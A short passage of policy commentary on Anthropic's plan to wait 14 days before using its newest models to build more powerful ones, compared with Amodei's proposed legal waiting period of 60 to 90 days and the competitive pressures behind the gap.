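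Anthropic has started with the practice and left writing the rules for later. This might produce better rules, because the company will know what burdens they impose. But if competition intensifies, the company might never write them.

Anthropic plans to experiment with waiting 14 days before using its newest models to develop more powerful ones, and Amodei proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days. The delay the company plans to try on its own is about a sixth to a quarter of the one it would accept if the law also bound its competitors. It may be shorter partly because it is a trial, but the difference is also what one would expect from a company that wants a strict rule and doesn't want to be the only one following it.
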